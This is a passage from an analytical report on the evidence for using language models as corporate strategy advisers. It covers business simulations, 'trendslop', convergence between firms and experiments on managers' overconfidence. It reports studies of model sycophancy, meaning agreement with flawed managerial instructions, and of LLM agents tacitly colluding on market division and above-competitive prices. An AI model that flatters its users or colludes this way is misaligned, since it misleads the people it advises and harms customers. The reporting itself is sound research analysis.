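Four of the six models that Allen and McDonald asked about the game could explain how to win it, so some had evidently been trained on text about it. The researchers therefore renamed the company, its products and its customers, and rewrote the briefing. None of the six could give any useful information about the game under its new name.

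Each run's score is the average of its total profit, total revenue, and final-year revenue from supercapacitors, after each is rescaled so that the worst run in the data gets 0 and the best gets 1.

Scores rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to the models of early 2025. The best of these, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, beat the average of 249 MBA students who played the same game. The later models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 scored below the students, although they did better than the earlier models on most other tests. They tended to make good profits from the old batteries and neglect the new ones. In one run, GPT-5 gave the instruction "Pause all QSC R&D due to long lead times" (QSC was the disguised name for supercapacitors).

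Allen and McDonald see a bias towards exploiting the existing business at the expense of future growth. But the prompt did not specify what to maximise, and profit makes up only a third of the score, so a model that took profit to be the goal could achieve it and still score badly. To check this, Allen and McDonald ran the game again with instructions to focus on the emerging technology. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still did worse than the earlier models had without the hint, so a misunderstanding about the goal explains only part of the gap. o3-mini did much worse with the hint because it overspent on supercapacitors and lost its job early.

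A more basic difficulty is that Back Bay Battery rewards early investment in the new technology because its designers wrote it to teach that balance. In an industry where the new technology never takes off, GPT-5's caution would have been correct. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) points out that simulations test performance against a known payoff structure, which is different from foresight about a real, unsettled future. The students were also taking a course on disruptive innovation and probably expected the twist, which makes them a demanding comparison. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so the decline may not have continued.

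### Dividing capital between business units

Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, gave models 13 scenarios about seven invented companies. In each scenario, the model read conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, then had to move capital between business units. The researchers used fixed rules to score each plan on how well it weighed the advice, whether it was bold enough for the company's situation, whether it took account of earlier decisions and whether it stayed within the financial limits.

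The five models broke the limits in only 5 of 65 runs. Their most common failure was moving too little money, which happened in 21 runs. But in one scenario, where a company had about eight months of cash left and its marketing head wanted a large shift towards a growing unit, Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21% of the capital, more than the finance and technology heads thought the company could bear. In another scenario, the market for a well-funded unit had shrunk by 35%, and the same model moved only 3%.

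This is weaker evidence than the battery game. Each model played each scenario once, no humans took part, and the five "frontier" models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The designers also decided how much boldness counted as correct, drawing partly on research by the consulting firm McKinsey, which found that companies that reallocate more capital over a decade create more value. Those companies may have had better investment opportunities.

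### Current models on real work

The closest evidence on current models comes from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes testing models on its staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grading the results by the standards applied to people. In October 2026 the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

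Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the successors of both. None met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

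None of these tasks involved corporate strategy. Planning research is the closest, because the planner has to decide which questions are worth the money, and the models' weaknesses at it would also matter to a board. For example, a firm that accepts a model's first attempt is told that sales are flat because the market is saturated, and does not learn about the repairs. But the best score rose by 17 points between the two reports, so a conclusion about what models cannot do may be out of date within months. The gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also suggests that general benchmarks are a poor way for a firm to choose a model for advice.

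### Can a model reason about a new kind of future?

Some strategy scholars think that better models will not help. In the debate that Chatterji and colleagues published, Felin argues that AI cannot do strategy because it learns correlations from the past, while strategy depends on causal theories about futures that have not happened. Felin asks readers to imagine a language model trained on every scientific text available in 1633, when Galileo was defending the view that the Earth goes round the Sun. Nearly all those texts put the Earth at the centre, so the model's answers would contradict Galileo.

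Felin adds that AI learns what works on average across many cases, while strategy concerns one firm with its own history and beliefs. Averages can hide the oddities that make a firm valuable. He cites Gius (2025), which found that disagreement among the judges of start-up competitions was the best predictor of a start-up's success. If that holds generally, an adviser that reports only the consensus discards useful information.

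Csaszar replies that humans also learn only from past experience. A computer can make up for mediocre judgement by searching a huge number of options, as chess programs do. It does not have to think like a person, just as an aeroplane does not have to flap its wings. Lakhani adds that most innovation recombines existing knowledge. Even the Wright brothers drew on about 30 years of earlier research and failure in aviation.

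In response to the point about recombination, Felin argues that someone needs a theory to identify which combinations are worth trying, because there are astronomically many and nearly all are useless. The Wright brothers, for example, did not try parts at random.

Lakhani also argues that AI should be compared with fallible experts, since executives rely on rules of thumb. He cites a study in which experienced dentists missed 49% of the dental problems they were looking for and saw problems in about 31% of healthy cases. This is a good reason not to demand perfection from AI, but it doesn't show that AI advice is better than an executive's. Dentists' errors are also easier to count than executives', because a later examination can show whether the dentists were right.

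Recent discoveries count against the strongest form of Felin's claim, that a language model cannot go beyond its training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Nobody had written those solutions down, so the models cannot have copied them. Felin also says that models trained only on texts from before a given date, such as 1913, merely repeat the dominant beliefs of their time. But his essay gives no test results, and those models are much smaller than the ones now making discoveries.

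The discoveries only partly support Csaszar and Lakhani's argument. In mathematics, a model can try a thousand approaches and keep the one that survives checking, but a firm deciding how to enter Morocco cannot test its options that way. Csaszar himself says that AI will become good at strategy only if researchers find ways to verify strategic judgements, for instance by testing forecasts of how a product launch will turn out. The open problems were also famous before any model worked on them, whereas a firm first has to find out what its problem is. The discoveries therefore show that models can do more than repeat the past, but not whether they can pick a good strategy when nobody can check the answer.

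### The same advice for everyone

A model can be capable of original work and still give stock advice when a manager asks an ordinary question. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, gave seven AI systems seven choices that managers often face:

- explore new markets or exploit the existing business
- centralise authority or decentralise it
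- favour short-term or long-term performance
- compete with other firms or collaborate with them
- pursue radical or incremental innovation
- differentiate the product or sell a standard one at the lowest cost
- automate people's work or use technology to augment it

The systems were ChatGPT, GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral. Each system answered each question 50 times, for a total of 2,450 answers. On most questions, nearly all the systems strongly favoured the same option. They preferred differentiation to low cost, augmentation to automation and the long term to the short term. They were divided only on whether to explore or exploit, where ChatGPT strongly favoured exploring.

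Romasanta and colleagues call this "trendslop", meaning advice that follows management fashion instead of the firm's circumstances. They attribute it to training on a huge amount of business writing in which "differentiation" and "collaboration" sound admirable and "commoditisation" sounds like failure, although they note that Walmart and Costco became giants by keeping costs low. This explanation is plausible, but they do not test it directly.

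Changing the prompt did not reliably steer ChatGPT away from its favoured answers. In more than 15,000 further trials, the researchers reversed the order of the options, told the model that it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, and promised it a reward. On differentiation and augmentation, no change made the favoured answer even 2% less likely. On the other five questions, the changes moved the answers by 22% on average, sometimes towards the favoured option and sometimes away from it. Most of this movement came from reversing the order of the options, which made the favoured answer 19% less likely.

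Another 15,000 or more trials varied the type of company, which could be a technology start-up, a bank, a hospital or a construction firm, and the detail of its description, from a few words to a full account. On average, this context shifted the answers by 11%. The order of the two options, which is unrelated to the company, seems to have mattered more than the type of company.

When ChatGPT did not have to pick one option, it often recommended both. Romasanta and colleagues call this the hybrid trap, because a firm that tries to be both distinctive and cheapest may end up as neither. The warning is sound for some choices, but players of Allen and McDonald's battery game usually do best when they protect the old business while investing modestly in the new one, so doing both can be a strategy. Advice to do both is useful if it includes a budget and a sequence, because without them a firm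 can use it to avoid the decision.

### When a steady preference is an error

These preferences may not be mistakes, because nobody knows the correct answers to the seven questions. Romasanta and colleagues write that neutral models would land near the middle of the scale, but an adviser who recommends differentiation half the time, regardless of the firm, is choosing at random.

Suppose that differentiation is right for 70% of the firms that ask. A model that recommends it to all of them is right 70% of the time, and a neutral one that picks at random is right 50% of the time. The biased model gives better advice on average, but its answer contains no information about the particular firm, so a board that already knew the 70% figure would learn nothing from it. The other 30% of firms would receive bad advice that sounds tailored to them.

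A good adviser would change its recommendation when the relevant facts change. The 11% shift suggests that the models change theirs too little, but this isn't conclusive, because being a bank or a hospital doesn't by itself determine whether an organisation should differentiate. A better test would use pairs of cases that differ only in one decisive fact, such as whether customers will pay more for a more reliable boiler, and check whether the recommendation switches.

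The order in which options are listed can change a model's recommendation. If a model recommends A when the question is "A or B?" and B when it is "B or A?", at least one of the answers reflects the order of the options rather than the business. A manager who asks only once won't notice this. Asking again with the options reversed takes a minute and shows whether the recommendation changes.

Human advisers also follow fashions. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) compares the findings with a long-standing complaint that consultants sell an impression of value. Romasanta and colleagues report no trials in which consultants or executives answered the same seven questions, so it is unclear whether people would give firms less fashionable advice. A board may at least know that a certain consultant always recommends restructuring,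 and discount the advice. A model's tendencies are harder to learn because they can change with each new version.

In the trials by Romasanta and colleagues, the models almost always favoured the long term, and ChatGPT favoured exploration. In the battery game, however, GPT-5 stopped investing in the future because the returns would take too long. The results may differ because the trials had models choose between two attractive or unattractive phrases, while the game had GPT-5 set a budget. A firm should therefore not assume that a model's general advice matches the plan it would produce from the firm's own figures.

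### Agreeing with the manager

A model can also err by changing its answer too readily. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user or say what the user seems to want to hear. The 2026 study *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* tested whether models objected to flawed instructions from a manager or went along with them. Responses differed between models, so the risk depends partly on which one a firm uses.

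Sycophancy and trendslop can occur together. A model might ignore three paragraphs about the greenhouse-heating market but still be influenced by the chief executive's remark that Poland looks promising. Its recommendation then reflects general fashion and the chief executive's opinion, and depends little on the facts about the firm. This weakens Csaszar and colleagues' case for AI as a devil's advocate, because although a model has no career to protect, its training may have rewarded agreement.

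A firm can check for this by having two people put the same case to the model, one who appears to favour the plan and one who appears to oppose it. If the model supports both, it has made them more confident without helping to resolve their disagreement. Separate experiments have studied how such support affects the people who receive it.

### Many firms with one adviser

Convergence is the growing similarity of firms that use the same or similar models. Unlike the effects discussed so far, which concern one firm at a time, it appears only when several firms are compared.

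Suppose that two makers of greenhouse heating each have a 20% chance of missing a threat, such as a cheap new heat pump. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If both rely entirely on one adviser, they miss it together, and the probability is 20%. For cases in between, let p be each firm's chance of missing the threat and ρ the correlation between their errors:

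P(both miss it) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 12%, three times the independent figure.

Neither firm's own risk of missing the threat has changed. The chance that at least one of them misses it falls from 36% with independent errors to 20% with a shared adviser, but the chance that both miss it rises. That increase matters most to outsiders, such as growers who need at least one supplier to survive, or a bank that has lent to both firms. A shared mistake is also harder to discover, because a firm often learns that its strategy is wrong by watching a rival do something else.

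Using different models may not restore independence, since the seven systems that Romasanta and colleagues tested mostly leaned the same way. Dai and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Stoeber and colleagues, that also found that models' strategic choices tend towards conformity.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared tool can leave firms worse off even when it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. Their example was hiring, but the result applies whenever firms choose from the same limited pool. Suppose two heating firms each want one of three distributors, which would bring either firm profits of €3 million, €2 million and €1 million respectively. One firm, chosen at random, picks first, and the other picks from the remaining two. Each firm's analysts correctly order two distributors that are next to each other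 in the true ranking 66.7% of the time, and their errors are independent of the other firm's. A shared tool does so 68.5% of the time. Under the Mallows model of random ranking errors, the average profit for a firm is as follows.

| | Rival uses its own analysts | Rival uses the shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own analysts | €2.241 million | €2.229 million |
| Firm uses the shared tool | €2.277 million | €2.236 million |

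A firm earns more with the tool whether or not its rival uses it. But when both firms use it, each earns €2.236 million, less than the €2.241 million each would have earned if both had used their own analysts. The firm that picks second chooses from the ranking after the top distributor has been taken, and if the ranking was wrong, the mistake affects its choice too. Its own analysts would have assessed the two remaining distributors afresh.

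The loss in this example is only about 0.25%, and it disappears once the tool orders more than about 69% of neighbouring pairs correctly. A much better tool is therefore worth sharing. The result matters when a tool is only slightly better than the judgement it replaces, because each firm still has a reason to adopt it but no reason to take the lost variety into account.

### Whether firms would use a common tool differently

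Csaszar expects firms to stay different by building different processes around the same models and feeding them different private data. The strategy scholar Jay Barney, like Sako, doubts that a tool open to everyone can bring a lasting advantage. Csaszar replies with the example of the internet in 1995. Access was spreading quickly, but Amazon and Google understood better than others what it made possible. Lakhani agrees that the advantage will come from learning to use the tool well.

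This argument is a good answer to whether some firms will profit more than others, but only a partial answer to whether they will make the same mistakes. Amazon and its rivals did not use the internet to decide which business to enter. Private data would make firms' errors less alike only if it changed the model's recommendations, and in the trials by Romasanta and colleagues, even detailed descriptions of a company had a modest effect. Firms that use a model to find objections or search for unusual options would probably keep more variety than firms that ask it what to do.

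The baseline for measuring AI's effect should be the similarity that existed before firms used it, rather than full independence. Evans notes in the same debate that consultants, investors and regulators already push organisations towards similar forms. If the managers of two heating firms went to the same business school and hired the same consultants, the firms' choices might have had a correlation of 0.3 before either used AI. The effect of AI is the change from that figure, which could be an increase or a decrease. Measuring it would take records of what similar firms chose before and after they began to consult the same models. Experiments on the models alone can show only that the pressure towards similarity exists.

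### Collusion without an agreement

Similar advice can also harm customers by weakening competition. In a Cournot market, firms decide how much to produce, and the total determines the price. Suppose the price of a boiler component is 130 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 10 to make. Two competing firms would each produce 40 units, sell them at 50 and make a profit of 1,600. If each produced only 30 units, the price would rise to 70 and each firm's profit to 1,800.

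Low output is hard to sustain. If one firm produces 30 units, the other can earn 2,025 by producing 45, leaving the first with 1,350. Firms that meet year after year can still keep output low if each expects the other to retaliate. Economists call this tacit collusion when the firms never communicate or make an agreement.

In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) let language models run firms in a simulated Cournot market with several products. The firms divided the market, each dominating particular products, although nobody had instructed them to collude. Specialisation can have innocent causes, such as one firm making a product more cheaply, so the pattern alone doesn't prove collusion. But in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that when models set prices directly, prices settled above the competitive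 level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far above.

In both studies the models made the decisions themselves, repeatedly and with quick feedback, whereas a board might consult a model about capacity once a year and can reject its advice. Yet two boards could separately ask how to protect their margins, receive the same sensible-sounding suggestion to avoid a price war, and both accept it for reasons they understand. Each board would have exercised its own judgement, but customers would still pay more. Competition law mostly depends on finding an agreement between the firms, and these boards would not have made one.

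## How AI advice changes a manager's judgement and confidence

A model's recommendation affects a firm only through the people who read it, because a manager may ignore good advice or see what is wrong with bad advice. Researchers have therefore tested how people use AI advice and found that it can make them more confident in a decision without improving the decision.

### Quality, confidence and calibration

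Advice can change the quality of a decision, the decision-maker's confidence in it, and how well that confidence matches the results (calibration). Evidence about one of these is easy to mistake for evidence about another. For example, the executives who told Capgemini that AI had improved their decisions may have been reporting how confident they felt.

Suppose a manager at the greenhouse-heating firm makes ten investment decisions alone, gives each a 60% chance of success, and sees five succeed. With AI advice, the manager makes ten more, gives each an 85% chance, and sees six succeed. The decisions have improved, but the gap between confidence and results has grown from 10 percentage points to 25. The gap matters because a manager who is 85% sure may sign a longer lease without a break clause.

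Forecasters often measure this with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. The manager's score worsened from 0.26 to 0.30, even though more of the decisions succeeded. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25, but it would not have distinguished the good investments from the bad ones. Ideally, a manager's confidence is right on average and higher for the better decisions.

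Experimenters mostly use expert ratings of a plan, or puzzles with known answers, instead of real outcomes. In a well-known early experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those using GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality when the tasks suited the model. On a task outside the model's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than consultants working without it. The uneven boundary between the two kinds of task became known as the "jagged frontier".

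### Revising a strategy with AI

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran an experiment closer to strategy. In December 2024 they recruited 1,349 managers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept the 976 who passed checks on attention and consistency. The managers had an average of four years' management experience. Each watched a three-minute video on causal reasoning in strategy, then wrote at least 250 words on how a technology start-up could halve restaurant food waste within five years and make a profit. They then estimated their plan's probability of success and rated their confidence in its reasoning from one to seven.

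All the managers then revised their plans. The researchers randomly assigned some to work alone and some to use GPT-4o through an ordinary chat window. Others used a purpose-built system in which one AI agent read each message and passed it either to an agent that generated strategies or to one that gave guidance. Both tools ran on GPT-4o, looked the same and were called Aristotle, so managers had no reason to expect more from one than the other. Two experts scored all 1,952 texts without knowing which group had written them.

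| Effect compared with working alone | GPT-4o | Three-agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, rated by experts (1 to 5) | +0.26 | −0.03 (not detectable) |
| Probability of success, estimated by experts | +6.2 points | −0.9 points (not detectable) |
| Probability of success, estimated by the manager | +1.7 points (borderline) | +3.3 points |
| Manager's confidence in the reasoning (1 to 7) | +0.21 | +0.23 |

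The managers' confidence rose by almost the same amount with both tools, but only GPT-4o improved the plans on average. Having help seems to have made the managers more confident, regardless of how much it improved the plans.

Camuffo and colleagues conclude that AI amplifies overconfidence. This conclusion fits the three-agent system better than GPT-4o. GPT-4o raised the experts' estimates of success by more than it raised the managers' own, so the managers who used it had some reason to feel more confident.

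People can also become more optimistic without AI. The managers initially gave their start-ups an average 63% chance of success, which is high for almost any start-up, and those who revised their plans without AI raised their estimates by another 5 percentage points. Across the whole sample, changes in managers' estimates correlated weakly with changes in expert-rated quality (0.17, or about 3% of the variation). A change in confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether a revision had improved the plan, with or without AI.

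The quality scores are also uncertain, since they are two experts' opinions of start-ups that nobody founded. When the researchers had language models score the same texts, GPT-4o again came out ahead, but the models' exact scores matched the experts' little more often than chance. The purpose-built system was a reduced version with three of its ten planned agents, and the researchers chose a fairly simple problem on which help would make little difference. Its poor average result therefore doesn't show that such systems are a waste of money, but a firm would want better evidence before paying extra for one.

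### Experienced managers and highly educated ones

The three-agent system may have helped some managers more than others. It raised expert-rated quality by 0.42 points among the 184 managers with at least ten years of management experience, and Camuffo and colleagues conclude that it did so without inflating their confidence. Among the 113 managers with doctorates, it raised their own estimates of success by 8.4 percentage points, with no detectable gain in quality.

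The experienced managers' confidence rose by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, more than the average for everyone who used the system. Their plans had also improved, so the increase may have been justified. The managers with doctorates gave higher estimates of success, but their ratings on the confidence scale hardly changed.

The evidence that quality gains differed between the two groups is also statistically weak. Managers with doctorates had an estimated gain of 0.16 points with a standard error of 0.24, so their true gain could easily have been as large as the experienced managers'. The two estimates differ by 0.26, with a standard error of about 0.32 if the groups do not overlap. The researchers call the trial exploratory, and with several subgroups and eight outcomes, some results will look significant by chance.

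The managers' messages suggest a possible reason for any difference. Among managers with doctorates, 64% of those who used the three-agent system asked it only one question, compared with 34% of those who used GPT-4o. Experienced managers more often asked the system to evaluate or refine what they had written. Someone who asks for criticism already has a plan and can compare the reply with their own reasons for it. But people in both AI groups sent only about two messages on average, so the experiment shows little about the effects of a management team working with a model for weeks.

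### Cognitive surrender

Automation bias, which psychologists were studying long before chatbots, is the tendency to follow a machine's advice with too little checking. It produces errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the machine didn't flag it. The greenhouse firm would make an error of commission if it entered Poland on a model's recommendation while its sales staff were reporting that Polish growers had stopped buying. It would make an error of omission if nobody looked at the repair complaints because the model's analysis hadn't mentioned them.

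*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own judgement. The paper contrasts this with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole, as when an accountant uses a calculator.

The three preregistered experiments had 1,372 participants, including those in a small online replication, and used seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a GPT-4o chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer on some problems and the obvious wrong one on others,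 each with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered problems in a laboratory, some with access to a chatbot. Those without access answered 45.8% of the problems correctly. Those with access answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot's answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time.

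The accuracy figures understate the chatbot's influence on people who used it, because they include problems where people didn't open the chat. Assuming the chatbot had no effect on those problems, correct advice raised accuracy by about 46 percentage points when people consulted it, and wrong advice lowered it by about 27.

Access to the chatbot would have helped on average even if it had been wrong more often than right. People's accuracy was 71.0% when the chatbot was right, 31.5% when it was wrong and 45.8% without it, so the chatbot needed to be right only about 36% of the time to break even. If it had been right 95% of the time and people had used it in the same way, their accuracy would have reached 69%. This is why Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender isn't inherently irrational, since someone who can't solve a problem may do well to copy from a source that usually can.

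Using the chatbot raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. People without it rated their overall confidence at 65%, and people with it at 77%. The chatbot was right about half the time, so its users answered roughly 51% of questions correctly, and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened from about 20 points to 26. Confidence was not detectably lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers.

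In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure solved 71.3% of problems correctly when its advice was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong. The chatbot could therefore make up for a lack of time only when its advice was correct.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. This raised the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%, though they still followed it more often than not. It also made them slightly more likely to follow right advice, so they were better at telling the two apart. The experiment also measured confidence after each answer, and people were about as sure when the advice was wrong as when it was right.

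The experiment combined rewards with feedback, so it cannot show which mattered more. A firm can reward managers for good decisions, but it can't tell them within seconds whether entering Morocco was a good decision. If feedback produced most of the effect, this partial remedy would not be available for strategic decisions.

Following a wrong answer is also an imperfect sign of surrender. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, and people without the chatbot were wrong more than half the time. Some of the 79.8% may have worked on the problem, made the usual mistake and then seen the chatbot give the same answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, notes that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A chief executive who already favours Poland could likewise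 read a model's case for it less closely.

### Giving up "I don't know"

A manager can accept an AI's answer, give a different one, or say that they don't know enough yet. In strategy, this last response is often very valuable, because a firm that waits can still choose later.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could always decline to answer. Some could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model the researchers chose partly because it got nearly all of these questions wrong.

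In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the experiment that measured confidence, participants with no money at stake rated theirs at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Across the experiments, people with no money at stake answered correctly 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. Since they got fewer answers right with AI, the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as leading people to answer questions they would otherwise have declined.

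The researchers then paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer and took away 10 cents for a wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing. These participants consulted the AI less and answered more accurately, but still rarely declined. When every question came with a reminder of the payment, people declined 41% of the time without AI and 8% with it. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines and office programs.

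Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone whose AI assistant has usually answered factual questions correctly has a fair reason to believe it about a uniform. The experiments show that a wrong answer can stop people from admitting ignorance, but not that people were foolish to believe it. The researchers also didn't test whether people would give up "I don't know" as readily with an AI that was usually right, where doing so might be an improvement.

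For a board, the comparable answer would be "not yet". A model asked which country to enter will usually name one, which can make the evidence seem more complete than it is. A board has more reason to keep "not yet" as an option than people answering the film questions did, because nobody can look up whether Moroccan growers will buy Dutch boilers in three years' time.

### Why advice might make people surer

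Advice may raise confidence partly because it contains useful information. That can't be the only reason, since confidence also rose with wrong answers and with a system that didn't improve the average plan. Researchers have proposed several other explanations.

People may treat a well-written answer as a well-founded one. Researchers could test this by giving managers the same analysis as rough notes or as polished prose and comparing their confidence. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, randomly showed people advice in bullet points or full prose, but did not report whether confidence differed between the two formats. They also randomly assigned 300 people to plan events with or without AI advice, and found that the advice raised people's confidence in the AI and in themselves. The researchers had removed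 an important step from each AI plan. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss that step, so the extra detail may have made an incomplete plan look thorough.

Another explanation is that accepting an answer takes much less effort than checking it. This fits the finding that people rejected more wrong advice when they were rewarded for accuracy. Reliance might also build on itself. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students described relying more on AI once they had stopped evaluating what it produced. But saved effort doesn't explain the film experiments well. Leaving an answer blank took the least effort, yet people with AI did it less often, even when they had to request the advice first. They may have wanted to give an answer and found the AI's good enough.

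Anchoring is the pull of a number or idea that someone has already seen, even when they know it is unreliable. It is easiest to measure with numerical estimates, using the weight that a person gives to advice:

w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a finance director expects a return of 10% from Morocco, reads a model's estimate of 16% and settles on 12%, then w, the weight given to the model's estimate, is one third. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move about a third of the way towards another person's advice. A weight near one would mean that the director had adopted the model's figure almost unchanged.

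The weight alone doesn't show why a director moved towards a figure, because the director might have adopted it after checking it carefully. A better test would give some directors the same 16% but tell them it came from a random number generator. Any movement towards it would be anchoring, and the additional movement when the figure came from a model would reflect trust or information. Asking directors to write down their own estimate first should weaken an anchor. The managers in Camuffo and colleagues' experiment all wrote a plan before they saw any AI advice, and their confidence still rose, so anchoring on a first impression is unlikely to be the main reason for the increase.

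Trust in AI as a source could also matter. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) gave 372 Danish family doctors descriptions of patients with possible urinary infections, along with a diagnostic result presented either as an AI prediction or as an ordinary dipstick test of equal accuracy. Any difference in how the doctors used the result must therefore come from the label. A similar experiment could give executives the same market analysis, attributed to a model, a consultant or a junior analyst.

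That comparison would also help show how much of the effect is specific to AI. Most of the experiments above compared people who had AI advice with people who had none, and a confident human consultant might have made the managers just as sure. A forecasting experiment has compared ChatGPT with discussion among peers, but for the other findings it is still unclear how much of the effect is due to AI in particular.

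### When the advice is usually right

The main objection to this evidence is that the models were weak or were deliberately set up to give wrong advice. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so following their advice will more often be right.

The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a case where managers would have done better by copying the best AI model than by relying on their own judgement. Language models and people predicted which of 30 technology ventures would raise more money through crowdfunding. The ventures launched after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the results. The best models, led by Gemini 2.5 Pro, were significantly more accurate than the 346 managers and three investors who took part. The most accurate person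 picked the winner in about three out of five comparisons.

Better AI advice can reduce a firm's errors even if managers become much worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose a tool is wrong 20% of the time and managers catch half of its errors, so 10% of decisions go wrong. A better tool is wrong 5% of the time, but its errors are so plausible that managers catch only a tenth of them. With the better tool, 4.5% of decisions go wrong, less than half as many as before.

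This counts every mistake equally. If each remaining error cost the firm more than about 2.2 times as much as the old ones, the firm would be worse off. That could happen if the better tool had improved mainly on routine choices and still failed on unusual ones, which are often the strategic ones. The film questions illustrate this on a small scale. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried them on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were often right on five of the six. All three failed on the most obscure question, which asked what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. A person who had found the first few answers correct would have had little reason to doubt that one.

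Whether to check AI advice depends on the stakes as well as on the tool. If e is the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss this would prevent and k the cost of checking, then checking is worthwhile when e × d × L > k. Suppose a manager can send someone to Morocco for two weeks to check a recommendation, at a cost of €20,000. If the recommendation is bad, the trip has a 30% chance of revealing this and saving €2 million. The trip is therefore worthwhile if the tool is wrong more than 3.3% of the time. If errors become so subtle that the trip would reveal only one in ten, that threshold rises to 10%.

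Nobody knows how reliable a model's strategic advice is, because results come slowly and new versions keep replacing the model. Managers are therefore likely to judge that advice by how well the model answers questions they can check, such as those about tax rules, where it may be much more reliable.

Accuracy also doesn't fully settle the question of human agency. A director who adopts a correct recommendation without understanding it has made a good decision but doesn't have their own reasons for it. This may not matter at first, but it does if gas prices have doubled two years later and someone has to work out whether the case for Morocco still holds. The director can ask the model again, but can't say which of the original assumptions has failed.

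None of these experiments compared weaker and stronger models with the same kind of manager, so how these effects balance is still unknown. *Theory-Based Acquisition Strategies* (2025), a trial registered with the American Economic Association, should provide evidence on a newer model and a more realistic decision. Camuffo and others plan to have at least 400 experienced managers from medical technology and biotechnology assess a real acquisition involving Biogen, using web search alone, GPT-5.4 or the purpose-built Aristotle system. The registry entry, last updated on 6 May 2026, lists the trial as in development and gives no results. Managers are due to take part until 30 November.

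The original plan made expert-rated quality a main outcome. The revised plan replaces it with the Brier score, which compares the managers' forecasts with what happens to the acquired business. This is a big improvement in principle, because it would measure calibration against real events. But all the managers are assessing the same deal, so the most optimistic will score best if it succeeds and the most pessimistic will score best if it fails, however well they reasoned. If AI simply makes managers more hopeful, their calibration could appear better or worse depending on how that one acquisition turns out. Their written reasoning may therefore be more informative than their scores. It will also be available sooner, since the main long-term result cannot be known before the last quarter of 2028.

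## How AI changes discussion and authority inside the organisation

Most experiments on confidence test one person using one model, but a strategic decision usually involves several people, who argue in meetings and answer to someone with the right to decide. AI advice can change how they argue and shift power between those who supply the information and those who make the choice.

### Asking ChatGPT or asking colleagues

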